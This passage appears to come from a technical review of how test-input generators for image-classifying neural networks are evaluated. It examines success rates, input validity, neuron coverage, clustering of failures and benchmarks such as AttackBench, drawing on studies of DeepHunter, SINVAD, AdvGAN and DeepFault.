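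The CIFAR-10 result differs from the original in the other direction. In the 2019 evaluation, the suspiciousness measure D\* rarely fooled the networks on CIFAR-10. With ten suspicious neurons, accuracy stayed between 90% and 100% on all three networks. In 2025, DeepFault fooled the network on 90.0% of the seeds, averaged over all three measures, so D\* must have succeeded on at least 70%. It is unclear whether the different network, larger changes or something else was responsible. As L2 norms, the changes were at least 11 times as large as in the original experiments, but as averages per pixel they could be nearly the same.

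### Outputs per seed

For DeepHunter, the same inequality gives a minimum of about 15 pictures per seed on ImageNet and 1.9 on MNIST, compared with about 12 on CIFAR-10.

DeepHunter's ASR on CIFAR-10 was less than a sixth of its ASR on MNIST, while its DDR was almost the same. Mzoughi and colleagues suggest that the low ASR may mean its perturbations are less effective on feature-rich datasets. But DeepHunter found failures for about the same share of seeds on both datasets, so it may have made many more attempts per seed on CIFAR-10. It also took 22 times as long per picture on CIFAR-10, although some of that increase must come from VGG16 being a larger network.

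DeepHunter's design also keeps its ASR low. According to Xie and colleagues, it records each failure and doesn't put it back into the pool for further mutation, so it can't raise its ASR by slightly varying a picture that already fools the network. It continues with pictures that the network still classifies correctly, and gives more mutations to those it has changed least so far. These rules suit a tool meant to explore many states of a network, but they lower the share of outputs that are failures.

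SINVAD's ASR on CIFAR-10 exceeds its DDR, so its output was uneven across the seeds. Mzoughi and colleagues interpret the gap as a focus on adversarial examples over defect detection. A simpler possibility is that SINVAD returned one picture for some seeds and none for the rest. If 652 of the 1,000 seeds gave a picture and 523 of those pictures were failures, the DDR would be 52.3% and the ASR 80.2%, as published. In that case, SINVAD's ASR is high partly because its denominator excludes the seeds without a picture.

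This is only a reconstruction, but it fits the other datasets. SINVAD's two rates are equal on MNIST, as they would be if each seed produced one picture. The researchers used the tool's original implementation on both datasets. Kang and colleagues, who designed SINVAD, had tested it on MNIST and on photographs of house numbers, but not on the more varied objects in CIFAR-10. Even for house numbers, they needed a larger autoencoder than for MNIST because of the colours and backgrounds.

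### SINVAD's perfect score

On ImageNet, SINVAD has a DDR and an ASR of 100%, the highest rates in the study. But Mzoughi and colleagues report that the generated pictures were invalid, such as black images. They had tried to adapt the autoencoder to larger pictures, but write that it could not handle ImageNet's complexity.

A tool that turns every seed black would score about 99.9% here without any search, like the grey-square generator described earlier. Neither rate includes a check for validity, so a broken generator can rank first.

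The other figures for this run suggest that something had gone wrong with the numbers too. Black pictures alone can't produce an infinite magnitude, because on a scale from 0 to 1, two pictures of this size can differ by an L2 norm of at most 520. The standard deviation of the magnitudes is listed as 0.0, although infinite values have no defined standard deviation. Perhaps the autoencoder returned values that weren't valid numbers, which some software would display as black.

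The researchers describe these results as extreme and uniform perturbations and count them as a failure of the tool. The results table still lists the 100% beside the rates of working tools, so a reader who ranked the four generators on ImageNet by either rate would put SINVAD first.

SINVAD can also produce pictures with unclear labels when it works as intended. Kang and colleagues use it with a suitable search target to create digits on the border between two labels, which even people can't clearly identify. Such pictures are useful for studying where a network switches from one label to another. But they no longer clearly match their seed's label, so counting every other answer as a failure would overstate both rates. How often this happened in the 2025 runs depends on the search target.

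### Magnitude as a measure of diversity

Mzoughi and colleagues use perturbation magnitude to judge which tool produces the most diverse tests. They treat a higher average as a sign of stronger perturbations and a higher standard deviation as a sign of greater diversity. SINVAD has the highest values of both on MNIST and CIFAR-10, so they call it the most diverse tool on these datasets.

This comparison treats a larger average magnitude of change as better, whereas most comparisons of attacks favour the tool that succeeds with a smaller change. A generator that replaced every seed with the same white square would have a very high average magnitude, even though its outputs would all be identical.

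The standard deviation comes closer to measuring diversity, but it only describes how much the sizes of the changes vary. A tool that changes a different pixel in every picture, always by 0.5, has a standard deviation of zero even though all its changes are different. Another tool could get a high standard deviation by adding the same pattern to every picture, faintly in some and strongly in others. Counting the different wrong labels, as Khan and colleagues did with the Pielou score, would at least measure the variety of the network's errors.

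Large changes also tend to vary more in absolute terms. Dividing the standard deviation by the average removes this effect and changes the ranking.

| Tool | Standard deviation / average, MNIST | Standard deviation / average, CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| DeepHunter | 0.26 | 0.40 |
| SINVAD | 0.15 | 0.17 |
| AdvGAN | 0.14 | 0.13 |
| DeepFault | 0.13 | 0.06 |

By this measure, DeepHunter's changes vary most on both datasets, and also on ImageNet if SINVAD's invalid results are excluded. This is unsurprising, because DeepHunter picks at random among eight transformations. The greater variety isn't evidence that it finds more kinds of defect.

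### Naturalness and time

The researchers found that high rates often came with low naturalness, especially on complex datasets, because a tool usually needs more aggressive changes to fool the network there. The ImageNet results fit this pattern well, though the most extreme point is due to SINVAD's invalid pictures. On CIFAR-10, DeepFault has the highest DDR and the worst LPIPS score. MNIST shows the opposite pattern, since AdvGAN has both the highest rates and the most natural pictures.

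A change with a larger magnitude doesn't always have a larger LPIPS distance. On MNIST, DeepFault's magnitude is about a thirtieth of AdvGAN's, but by LPIPS its pictures are less similar to their seeds than AdvGAN's are. The LPIPS scores use features from AlexNet, which was trained on large colour photographs, so they may not be very reliable for small grey digits. Mzoughi and colleagues acknowledge that other measures of naturalness might give conflicting results, and that visual quality is subjective.

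The tools also had unequal search budgets. On ImageNet, DeepHunter took 1,080 seconds per picture and reached a DDR of 34.0%, while AdvGAN took 60 seconds and reached 32.0%. With 1,000 seeds, chance alone could produce a gap of about two points, so DeepHunter took 18 times as long for hardly any difference in DDR.

Execution time per picture depends on how many pictures the training time is spread over. Mzoughi and colleagues timed each tool on ten seeds and recorded 15.6 seconds per picture for AdvGAN on MNIST. Xiao and colleagues reported less than 0.01 seconds for 1,000 pictures once AdvGAN was trained. The 15.6 seconds presumably includes training, as Mzoughi and colleagues say their figure for SINVAD does. If so, using 1,000 seeds would cut AdvGAN's time per picture to about a hundredth of that figure.

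### What the researchers concluded

Mzoughi and colleagues advise testers to choose a tool according to the dataset, the aim of the tests and the available computing power. They recommend AdvGAN for simpler datasets, because it balances high rates with natural changes, and DeepHunter for natural-looking tests on complex ones. DeepFault's DDRs of 1.0%, 90.0% and 42.6% have the widest range of any tool in the study, while DeepHunter's are the least spread out. Mzoughi and colleagues nevertheless write that DeepFault performs consistently, and Mzoughi repeats in the thesis that it is more stable across tasks.

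The researchers warn that their findings may not extend beyond image classification, and that their choice of datasets and models could bias the conclusions. Each dataset also has only one network. When a tool's rate falls from CIFAR-10 to ImageNet, the network, image size, number of classes and perturbation size have all changed at once. Testing several settings on the same network would show much more directly whether DeepFault is a poor tool for digits or only had too small a step size.

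## When a misclassified input is not a separate defect

SINVAD's black ImageNet pictures counted as failures although nobody could tell what their correct labels were. Less obvious cases can also inflate a rate. Before treating a failure as evidence of a new defect, a tester must check whether the generated input is valid, whether it still has its seed's label, and whether an earlier failure revealed the same weakness. Neither the DDR nor the ASR includes these checks.

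*When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs* (Riccio and Tonella, 2022) shows pictures with the first two problems. One DeepXplore setting, which brightens the whole image, turned some images of digits almost completely white. Nobody can read them, but the network still labels them. SINVAD altered a photograph of a house number 5 until people read it as a 1. That picture is valid, but the generator records the label "1" as a failure even though it is now correct.

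The third problem arises only when there is more than one picture. Suppose a generator finds a 7 that the network classifies as a 1 and then makes 50 copies that each differ in one background pixel. All 51 pictures may be valid sevens that the network misclassifies, but the errors almost certainly have the same cause.

### Valid pictures with the wrong label

Riccio and Tonella call an input valid if a person can confidently give it one of the network's labels. A picture of a car is therefore invalid for a network that classifies animals. A valid picture doesn't have to be realistic, since people can recognise a dog in a heavily edited picture.

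The researchers compared five generators. DeepXplore and DLFuzz change pixels. SINVAD and Feature Perturbations use generative models. DeepJanus converts a digit into a vector drawing, moves its control points and converts the result back to an image. The tasks were to classify MNIST digits, house-number photographs from SVHN, and ImageNet images. Each tool produced 100 failures for each digit task. For ImageNet, each produced 20 except DeepJanus, which did not run on it. All the seeds were images of the digit 5 for the digit tasks and of pizza for ImageNet.

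Two programs, DAIV and SelfOracle, checked whether each picture was valid. The researchers also recruited 220 people through a crowdsourcing site. Each picture went to two of them, who either chose a label or answered that it didn't belong to the task. The human figures below leave out pictures on which the two disagreed about validity. The last column is the product of the two before it.

| Task | Tool | Valid by DAIV | Valid by SelfOracle | Valid by people | Valid pictures that kept their label | Valid with label kept |
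|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | DeepXplore | 35% | 35% | 81% | 92% | 75% |
| MNIST | DLFuzz | 37% | 85% | 100% | 99% | 99% |
| MNIST | SINVAD | 97% | 100% | 100% | 58% | 58% |
| MNIST | Feature Perturbations | 90% | 100% | 99% | 54% | 53% |
| MNIST | DeepJanus | 97% | 100% | 100% | 93% | 93% |
| SVHN | DeepXplore | 51% | 99% | 77% | 79% | 61% |
| SVHN | DLFuzz | 100% | 100% | 96% | 50% | 48% |
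| SVHN | SINVAD | 100% | 100% | 90% | 9% | 8% |
| SVHN | Feature Perturbations | 99% | 100% | 81% | 46% | 37% |
| SVHN | DeepJanus | 0% | 1% | 61% | 9% | 5% |
| ImageNet | DeepXplore | 100% | 100% | 90% | 94% | 85% |
| ImageNet | DLFuzz | 100% | 100% | 100% | 95% | 95% |
| ImageNet | SINVAD | 100% | 100% | 60% | 83% | 50% |
| ImageNet | Feature Perturbations | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Validity alone is not enough. People accepted 90% of SINVAD's images as house numbers, but only 9% of the accepted ones still showed a 5. A generative model can turn one digit into another through a series of plausible digits, so a search can cross into another class while every picture still looks normal. Huang, Zhao and colleagues (2023) also point out in *Hierarchical Distribution-Aware Testing of Deep Learning* that changes to a model's compressed representation of a picture can move the picture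 further than the smallest distance between real pictures of different classes.

DLFuzz's result on house numbers is harder to explain, because its changes are usually faint, yet half of its valid pictures lost their label. Riccio and Tonella note that the pixel-changing tools at most limit each individual change, not the total, so small changes can add up. The originals may also be hard for people to read, since SVHN photographs are only 32 by 32 pixels and sometimes include parts of neighbouring digits. The published results have no baseline for unaltered house numbers, so some of the "lost" labels may be ordinary misreadings.

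### Correcting a success rate

If people check a sample of the failures, correcting the attack success rate is simple:

corrected ASR = raw ASR × share of failures that are valid × share of valid failures that kept their label

In the 2025 comparison by Mzoughi and colleagues, SINVAD had an ASR of 89.0% on MNIST. Multiplying this by the human results above gives 89.0% × 100% × 58%, or about 52%. The two studies used different setups, and one used only fives, so the 52% is only an illustration.

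The correction can reverse a ranking. Suppose SINVAD has a raw ASR of 90% on house numbers and DeepXplore has 20%. Multiplying these rates by the shares in the last column, 8% and 61%, gives 7% and 12%.

The defect detection rate needs a different correction because one good failure is enough for a seed to count. If a seed has s failures and each has an independent chance q of being valid with its label kept, the seed still counts with probability

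1 − (1 − q)ˢ

With q = 0.58, a seed with one failure has a 58% chance of still counting towards the DDR, and a seed with five has a 99% chance if the failures are independent. Failures from one seed seldom are. Once a search has turned a 5 into a 1, its next few pictures will probably be 1s too. The safest method is to check each seed's failures and then recount the seeds.

Disputed pictures make the results less certain. For SINVAD on ImageNet, the two assessors agreed about only 10 of the 20 pictures. They accepted six of these as valid, and five of the six kept their label, so the 50% in the table is five pictures out of ten. The true share could range from 25%, if none of the disputed pictures was a proper test, to 75%, if all of them were. On the house numbers, the assessors disagreed about 24% to 32% of the pictures. *HyperNet-Adaptation for Diffusion-Based Test Case Generation* (2026)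 reports such cases more openly, with a separate ambiguity score for the share of pictures that people marked "unsure".

The formula also removes some real mistakes. If a 5 has turned into a 1 and the network outputs "7", the network is wrong by either label. If the network still outputs "5", it has misclassified a 1, but the generator records no failure. To catch both kinds of mistake, a tester would have to show people the apparent successes as well as the failures, and compare the network's output with the label people give each new picture.

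The last choice is which denominator to use. Suppose a generator makes 100 pictures and the network misclassifies 50 of them. People confirm that 30 of those 50 are valid and keep their label, and 45 of the other 50 pictures also meet both conditions. Dividing the 30 confirmed failures by all 100 pictures gives a corrected ASR of 30%, which measures how much of the generator's output is useful. Dividing by the 75 valid tests instead gives 40%, which measures how often the network fails on valid tests. A generator that makes many invalid pictures looks worse by the first rate than by the second.

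### When software checks validity

Having people check validity is slow and expensive, so DAIV and SelfOracle try to automate it. Both use a variational autoencoder trained on the same images as the network under test. The autoencoder reconstructs unfamiliar images poorly, so both tools reject images whose reconstruction error exceeds a threshold. DAIV sets this threshold by comparing the normal data with a deliberately unsuitable dataset, such as images of clothing for a digit network, while SelfOracle uses only the normal data.

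Riccio and Tonella report that 84% of the generated pictures were valid according to these programs. That average appears to give the three tasks equal weight, although ImageNet supplied only 80 of the 1,080 pictures and both programs accepted all of those. Counting every picture equally gives about 78%.

The programs agreed with people about 78% of the time on average, but some of the disagreements were extreme. People agreed that 75 of DeepXplore's MNIST pictures were valid and 18 were not. Both programs accepted all 18 invalid pictures and rejected at least 60 of the valid ones. On ImageNet, the programs accepted six pictures that both assessors had rejected. Riccio and Tonella explain that the autoencoder had learned so many small features from ImageNet that it could rebuild almost anything, including a patchwork of parts that meant nothing to people.

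DAIV comes from an earlier study by Dola, Dwyer and Soffa (2021), in *Distribution-Aware Testing of Neural Networks Using Generative Models*. They used it to check the outputs of DeepXplore, DLFuzz and DeepConcolic on four digit networks and four house-number networks. DeepConcolic adapts a method from ordinary software testing that combines real runs of a program with logical reasoning about its possible paths. On average, the autoencoder rejected 42% of the tests, including everything that DeepConcolic produced. (DeepConcolic worked from a single seed, while the other tools had 500 per dataset.)

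DeepXplore's invalidity rate depended so heavily on the kind of change that a single figure would mean little. On the digit networks, the autoencoder rejected more than 90% of the tests that covered part of the picture with a patch, but fewer than 1% of those that used the blackout setting. For changes in brightness, it rejected 94% on one network, 63% on another and under 1% on the other two.

Dola and colleagues repeated the check with PixelCNN++, a generative model that directly estimates how probable a picture is. It also rejected all of DeepConcolic's tests, but its results for DLFuzz were very different from those of the earlier check. Counting the later study, there are now five estimates of how many of DLFuzz's MNIST tests are invalid.

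| Judge | Share of DLFuzz's MNIST tests rejected |
|---|---|
| People, in the study by Riccio and Tonella | 0% |
| SelfOracle, in the same study | 15% |
| DAIV, in the same study | 63% |
| DAIV's autoencoder, in the study by Dola and colleagues | Under 1% to 46%, depending on the network |
| PixelCNN++, in the study by Dola and colleagues | 100% |

(The 15% doesn't fit Riccio and Tonella's own comparison with people, in which SelfOracle accepted all 99 of the DLFuzz digits that the assessors agreed on.)

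The two studies did not use identical tests, but results of 0% and 100% differ too much for that to be the main reason. The programs measure how closely a picture resembles the training data, while people look for a readable digit. Every MNIST digit has a plain black background, and DLFuzz adds faint noise that people ignore but that appears in none of the training pictures. The human result is more believable for DLFuzz, whose designers also found that the object had not changed in any of the 366 failures they inspected.

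Dola and colleagues also added the autoencoder's score to DeepXplore's search to find failures that resemble the training data. With the same 200 seeds per dataset, the tool found over five times as many valid tests on the digit networks and 1.6 times as many on house numbers. The average time per valid test fell from 4.7 to 1.7 minutes. But the same autoencoder guided the search and determined which tests counted as valid, so it is unclear how many of the extra tests people would have accepted.

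More recent studies again rely on human evaluators. *Benchmarking Generative AI Models for Deep Learning Test Input Generation* (Maryam, Biagiola and Stocco, 2024) used 364 human evaluations to compare three kinds of generative model. Diffusion models produced the most valid failures on complex images such as those in ImageNet.

*Latent Regularization in Generative Test Input Generation* (2026) tested whether pulling a model's latent vectors towards their average keeps the generated images valid. Without this step, two assessors accepted 11 of 25 MNIST failures (44%) as valid, and the tool used 42 seeds per accepted failure. With a moderate pull, the acceptance rate rose to 80%. The samples are small (the 44% has a standard error of about 10 percentage points), but seeds per accepted failure is a useful measure because a tool can't improve it by producing unreadable images.

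### Neuron coverage, naturalness and evenness

Many generators use neuron coverage to guide their search, on the theory that a test which activates new parts of the network is more likely to reveal something new. Its definition is

neuron coverage = neurons whose output exceeds a threshold on at least one test / all neurons

In a small example from Harel-Canada and colleagues, neuron coverage falls from 67% to 17% when the threshold rises from 0 to 0.75, because four of the six neurons exceed the lower threshold and only one exceeds the higher. Coverage-guided testing is still popular. *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (Guo, Tao and colleagues, 2025) surveys 89 studies, the earliest from 2017.

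Unreadable pictures can also raise coverage. In one example from Dola and colleagues, DeepXplore's first 100 valid tests covered 69% of a small digit network's neurons, and adding 100 invalid tests raised this to 81%. Across all their experiments, invalid tests covered at least as much of the network as valid ones 72% of the time.

Harel-Canada and colleagues tested whether higher coverage goes with better tests. They gave two attacks, PGD and Carlini–Wagner (which looks for a small change that succeeds), the added goal of activating the neurons in a layer more evenly. By varying the weight of this goal and other settings, they produced 2,095 test suites of 100 pictures each for eight networks. They measured how strongly coverage correlated with attack success, the naturalness of the pictures, and how evenly the network's answers were spread over the labels.

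One of their two naturalness scores was the Fréchet inception distance. An image network called Inception turns every picture into a list of features. If the original pictures have average features μ₁ and covariance matrix C₁, and the altered pictures have μ₂ and C₂, then

FID = ‖μ₁ − μ₂‖² + trace(C₁ + C₂ − 2(C₁C₂)^½)

The first term of the FID compares the average features, and the second compares how the features vary together. The Inception score is high if the network confidently gives each picture one label and the set contains many labels. Neither score suits handwritten digits, so the researchers left MNIST out of this part. The FID values are rough because 100 pictures are too few to estimate the covariance of about 2,000 features well.

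For evenness they used the Pielou score:

evenness = −(p₁ ln p₁ + … + p_C ln p_C) / ln C

Here C is the number of labels and pᵢ is the share of pictures the network labels i. If a digit network labels half the pictures "3" and the other half "8", the score is ln 2 / ln 10, or 0.30.

The researchers counted a result as support for coverage only if the correlation was positive, statistically significant and at least 0.7.

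| Quality of the tests | Results that supported coverage | Negative correlations |
|---|---|---|
| Attack success | 2 of 64 | 33 of 64 |
| Naturalness | 1 of 64 | 44 of 64 |
| Evenness of predicted labels | 3 of 64 | 21 of 64 |

Even the two supporting results for attack success are hardly separate evidence, because both come from the same network and the same attack, at neighbouring thresholds. However, a correlation of 0.7 is a demanding standard. On ResNet56, a CIFAR-10 network, the correlations at the two middle thresholds were between 0.52 and 0.59 for both attacks. The results are good evidence that coverage is an unreliable sign of good tests, but weaker evidence that it is harmful.

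### Pooling different perturbation limits

The PGD suites used three L-infinity limits (0.1, 0.2 and 0.3), and the published correlations with attack success combine them. Combining the limits can hide or reverse a relationship. In the following invented example, each limit has three suites.

| Limit | Coverage of the three suites | Attack success of the three suites |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 20%, 22%, 24% | 40%, 35%, 30% |
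| 0.2 | 24%, 26%, 28% | 60%, 55%, 50% |
| 0.3 | 28%, 30%, 32% | 80%, 75%, 70% |

At every limit, higher coverage goes with lower success, with a correlation of −1. But larger changes raise both coverage and success, so the correlation across all nine suites is +0.76, which would have counted as strong support for coverage. If larger changes lowered coverage instead, pooling the suites could create a negative correlation where none exists. The combined figures can't show which of these happened, if either did. The Carlini–Wagner suites could have a similar problem, because the researchers varied how confident the network had to be in its wrong answer, and a more confident mistake usually needs a larger change.

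Another result from the same study is less vulnerable to this problem. As the weight of the activation goal rose from 0 to 100,000, the average attack success rate fell at every step, from 65% to 35%. If the researchers tested each weight equally often with each limit, the limits can't explain the drop. But the drop may only show that adding any second goal makes an attack less successful.

Noise of 0.2 is enough to make most CIFAR-10 photographs unrecognisable, so at a noise limit of 0.3, some of the pictures that the study counts as both successful attacks and detected defects may be invalid.

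### Many failures with one cause

In software testing, one bug can make many tests fail. The simplest way to allow for this with a classifier is to group failures by their correct label and predicted label. *Learning-Based Testing for Deep Learning* (2025) calls each such pair a fault type, for example a 7 that the network classifies as a 1. With ten labels there are 10 × 9 = 90 types. The paper's proposed method for choosing tests covered fewer types than two older methods, which a plain count of failures would not have shown. The BayesWarp evaluation counts distinct predicted classes, which is a coarser measure of the same kind.

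Label pairs are easy to count but only loosely related to causes. A network might read some sevens as ones because the top stroke is short and others because they lean, and both errors would count as one type. Trouble with dark backgrounds could produce mistakes of many types.

Aghababaeyan, Abdellatif and colleagues (2021), in *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks through Test Case Diversity*, group failures by how similar the pictures are. They describe each misclassified picture by 512 features from the image network VGG-16, plus its correct and predicted labels. They reduce this data to fewer dimensions and run a clustering algorithm that finds dense groups and leaves out isolated pictures. They count each cluster as one defect, which they call a "fault". The table shows three of their six networks.

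| Network and dataset | Misclassified pictures | Clusters | Pictures per cluster |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet-5, MNIST | 9,270 | 85 | 109 |
| LeNet-5, SVHN | 3,160 | 147 | 21 |
| 12-layer network, CIFAR-10 | 2,880 | 187 | 15 |

The MNIST network made more than three times as many mistakes as the CIFAR-10 network, but its mistakes fell into fewer than half as many clusters. If clusters correspond to defects, the number of failures can be a poor guide to the number of defects.

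To test that assumption, the researchers retrained two CIFAR-10 networks once for each of the ten largest clusters, adding 85% of the cluster's pictures to the original training data and testing on the remaining 15%. The retrained 12-layer network classified 67% of the held-out pictures correctly on average, compared with 28% of the pictures in other clusters. For the second network, the figures were 69% and 30%. The original networks had misclassified all of these pictures.

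The gap of about 39 percentage points is good evidence that pictures in a cluster have something in common that retraining can fix. The 28% may mean that some clusters share a cause, but two training runs of the same network never make exactly the same mistakes, so retraining without any extra pictures might also have corrected some mistakes. The clusters also included misclassified training pictures, so the retrained networks may have been trained on some of the pictures used to test them.

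All of these were ordinary pictures from the datasets, and the method may work less well for generated ones. Fifty altered copies of one seed have very similar features, so they would probably end up in the same cluster even if they failed for different reasons. The number of clusters would then be closer to the number of seeds that had at least one failure, which the DDR already measures.

Clustering has become a common way to count defects in research on test selection, which means choosing pictures to label from an existing collection. *CAFD* (2026) calls it "highly misleading" to compare selection methods by failure rates and counts clusters instead. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Empirical Insights of Test Selection Metrics under Multiple Testing Objectives*, report both failures and clusters for 15 selection methods on images, text and Android apps. Reporting both seems wise,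 because the number of clusters depends on settings such as the minimum cluster size, while anyone can recount the failures.

### Can retraining repair the failures?

Developers usually repair a neural network by adding the inputs it misclassified to its training data and training it again. If retraining on the failures found by one tool also fixes those found by another, the two tools have probably found the same weaknesses.

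*Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2022) compared DeepHunter with two attacks, FGSM and PGD, on four image datasets. The attacks made the networks fail significantly more often, so a ranking by success rate would put DeepHunter last. But retraining a network against the attacks did not repair the failures DeepHunter had found, and it caused a small but statistically significant drop in accuracy on DeepHunter's images. Retraining on DeepHunter's images did not repair the failures found by the attacks either.

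An earlier study had suggested that this was because DeepHunter can rotate and blur pictures, which FGSM and PGD can't do. Yang and colleagues therefore restricted DeepHunter to changes of pixel values, such as contrast, brightness and noise, and got the same result. They conclude that the two kinds of tool find different defects. Another possible explanation is that DeepHunter made larger changes. The researchers limited how much the two attacks could change each pixel, but DeepHunter has its own rules, so it may have changed the brightness by more than the retrained networks had learned to handle. In either case, a tester who kept only the tool with the highest success rate would have missed failures that retraining against that tool does not fix.

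The study also found no significant difference between retraining on failures that raised neuron coverage and on failures that did not. The retrained networks were less accurate on unaltered pictures than the original networks. Pei and colleagues had improved accuracy by up to 3% by retraining on failures that DeepXplore found, so the effect seems to depend on the tool, the network and the retraining method.

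Retraining is risky when a generated input's correct label differs from its seed's. Testers normally add a misclassified input to the training data with its seed's label, but that label would be wrong for 91% of SINVAD's valid house-number pictures. The network would learn to classify a clear 1 as a 5, so retraining would introduce a defect where the network had been correct.

### Failures that matter anyway

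Security researchers have good reason to object to discarding unnatural failures. An attacker can submit any picture, including one that no camera would take. If a face recognition lock opens for a meaningless pattern of dots, the pattern is invalid by Riccio and Tonella's definition, but the lock is still broken. Riccio and Tonella accept part of this argument, writing that tools that change pixels are more relevant to security testing than to testing how a system works in normal use.

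Invalid inputs can also occur without an attacker, for example when a camera malfunctions. Dola and colleagues suggest placing a detector in front of the network to reject unfamiliar pictures. Invalid tests would then be useful for testing the detector, since each one it accepts reveals a weakness in it.

Repeated failures carry some information too. If a generator finds 500 failures around one seed, the network's mistake covers a whole region of similar pictures, and blocking one of them would not help much. How much this matters depends on how often such pictures occur. The 2023 paper by Huang and colleagues builds this into its measure of robustness, which weights each region of inputs by its probability:

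overall robustness = sum over all regions of (probability of the region × robustness within it)

For example, suppose the network fails on 2% of the pictures in a region that contains half of all real inputs, and on 80% of those in a region that contains one in a thousand. Failures in the first region then make up 1% of all real inputs and those in the second only 0.08%, although a generator would find failures far more easily in the second. The first weakness is therefore more urgent in ordinary use, but an attacker would choose the second.

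None of these arguments applies when a generator changes an input's correct label. If it turns a 5 into a 1 and the network outputs "1", the network is correct, regardless of who chose the picture or how often it occurs.

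## Comparisons with perturbation and search budget held equal

In the simplest fair comparison, both generators run on the same correctly classified seeds, with the same limit on the size of changes and the same number of queries per seed. The tester states the norm, the limit and the brightness scale, then measures the changes in the saved images, because a tool's code might not enforce the limit given in its settings.

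Some generators have no setting that limits the size of a change. For these, Carlini and colleagues suggest choosing a threshold, reporting it, and counting every larger change as a miss. This works for any generator whose changes can be measured, but it penalizes tools that stop at their first failure. If the threshold is 0.1 and a tool stops at a failure of size 0.12, the result counts as a miss, although a little more searching might have produced a failure of size 0.08. Building the limit into the search is better where the code allows it.

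A shared limit removes the advantage of larger changes. It doesn't settle which limit to use, and the answer can decide the winner.

### Success curves that cross

Wu and colleagues plotted success rate against L2 distance for several attacks on CIFAR-10, including BIM, which repeats FGSM in small steps, and MIA, which also carries some momentum from one step to the next. MIA succeeds more often at smaller distances and BIM at larger ones, with the curves crossing near a success rate of 100%. Two papers that compared the attacks at different distances could therefore report different winners and both be right. Beyond the crossing, both attacks succeed on almost every picture, so BIM's lead must be small, but a table that marks the best result in bold would hide that.

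Most of the earlier attack papers that Wu and colleagues surveyed compared success at one point or a few. Some also drew curves, but without any number to summarise them. Wu and colleagues propose the following method:

1. Choose a range of perturbation magnitudes. Their MNIST example uses L2 distances from 0 to 3.
2. Divide the range into parts. They tried 5, 10 and 20.
3. Run each attack with many different settings, and keep only its best result in each part.
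4. Fit a curve through these results. The default is a fifth-order polynomial, which needs more than five parts. With five or fewer, they recommend joining the points with straight lines.
5. Compute the area under the curve. The attack with the larger area wins.

Attacks that work only by querying the network can be measured by number of queries as well as by success and distance. For these attacks, Wu and colleagues hold one of the three quantities roughly constant. In one example, they fix the L2 distance at about 3 and plot success against the number of queries.

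The area under the curve uses every point on it, but which generator has the larger area can depend on the range of budgets. Suppose generator P leads by 10 percentage points at every budget up to 1, and generator Q leads by 4 points at every budget above 1. P's area is larger by 0.10 − 0.08 = 0.02 over the range from 0 to 3, but Q's is larger by 0.12 − 0.10 = 0.02 over the range from 0 to 4. Both ranges are reasonable, so a tester should choose one before seeing the results and have a reason for it, such as ending the range at the largest change that leaves labels readable.

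Step 3 takes a lot of computation, and it favours tools with many settings. Every measured rate contains some chance variation, so the best of 50 results will look better than the best of two even if all the settings are equally good. Choosing the settings on one group of seeds and measuring the rates on another would remove this bias. Wu and colleagues acknowledge the amount of computation, and say they know no way to find the right polynomial except by trying several. Polynomials of order below five gave curves that went below 0% or above 100%. Straight lines seem preferable because they can't do that.

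### The smallest change for each seed

For each seed, a tester can also record the size of the smallest change with which the generator caused a failure. These sizes give the success rate at every perturbation limit.

Seeds for which the generator found nothing are difficult to handle. The table shows three hypothetical generators on the same four seeds.

| Generator | Seed 1 | Seed 2 | Seed 3 | Seed 4 | Mean over successes | Median, with misses infinite |
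|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| E | 0.02 | None | None | None | 0.02 | Infinite |
| F | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.14 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| G | 0.03 | 0.05 | None | None | 0.04 | 0.05 |

E has the best mean over successes of the three generators and F the worst, even though only F succeeded on every seed. This mean leaves out failed seeds, so a generator scores better if it fails on the hard ones.

Taking the median and counting misses as infinite puts E last. The medians in the table are the smallest budgets that give success on at least half of the seeds. Software that averages the two middle values would give 0.075 for F and infinity for G, so a paper should say which rule it uses. *Accurate, reliable and fast robustness evaluation* (2019) reports median distances for its attacks and plots them against the number of queries. It draws no line for an attack that succeeded on fewer than half of the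 images, which amounts to counting misses as infinite.

The median does not reflect how a generator performs on the harder half of the seeds. Generators F and G have the same median, 0.05, although G found no failures for seeds 3 and 4. The difference becomes clear when the median is reported with the share of seeds for which each generator found no failure, which is 0% for F and 50% for G.

### AttackBench and its optimality score

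*AttackBench* combines an attack's distances and misses under a fixed number of queries into one score. The score is based on the curve of the network's accuracy against the perturbation budget. A strong attack lowers accuracy at small budgets, so the area under the curve is small. The paper calls 1 minus the accuracy the attack success rate, but this rate counts seeds, so it is a defect detection rate.

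To judge how small the area could be, the benchmark takes the smallest change that any of the tested attacks found for each picture. These changes define an imaginary best attack. The score is then

optimality = (ρ × ε₀ − area for the attack) / (ρ × ε₀ − area for the best attack)

where ρ is the network's accuracy on unaltered pictures and ε₀ is the smallest budget at which the best attack has fooled the network on every picture. Both areas run from 0 to ε₀. An attack that finds nothing within ε₀ scores 0, and one that matches the best known change on every picture scores 100%.

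The area is the average distance per picture, with misses and distances above ε₀ counted as ε₀, because each picture adds to the accuracy until the budget reaches its distance. For the four invented seeds, the best known distances are 0.02, 0.05, 0.10 and 0.14, so ε₀ is 0.14. The network was right on all four, so ρ is 1.

| Generator | Area | Optimality |
|---|---|---|
| E | 0.11 | 48% |
| F | 0.08 | 96% |
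| G | 0.09 | 80% |
| Best known, seed by seed | 0.0775 | 100% |

The score separates F from G, which the median did not. One weakness is that the hardest picture alone sets ε₀. A generator H that needs exactly twice F's change on every seed scores 48%. If seed 4 were much harder, so that F needed 1.4 instead of 0.14, ε₀ would rise to 1.4 and H's score would rise to 95%, although H would still need twice F's change on every seed. When ε₀ is large, the score depends mainly on misses, and small and moderate changes score almost the same.

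### What AttackBench tested

The benchmark allows each attack 2,000 queries per image, counting both forward passes, which return the network's output, and backward passes, which compute a gradient. An attack that uses one of each per step therefore gets 1,000 steps. Limiting steps instead of queries would be less fair, because some attacks query the network several times per step.

A wrapper around the network counts queries. After 2,000, it returns only correct answers and zero gradients, so the attack keeps running but can't find new failures. The wrapper also saves the failure with the smallest perturbation, since some programs return their last image even if an earlier one was better.

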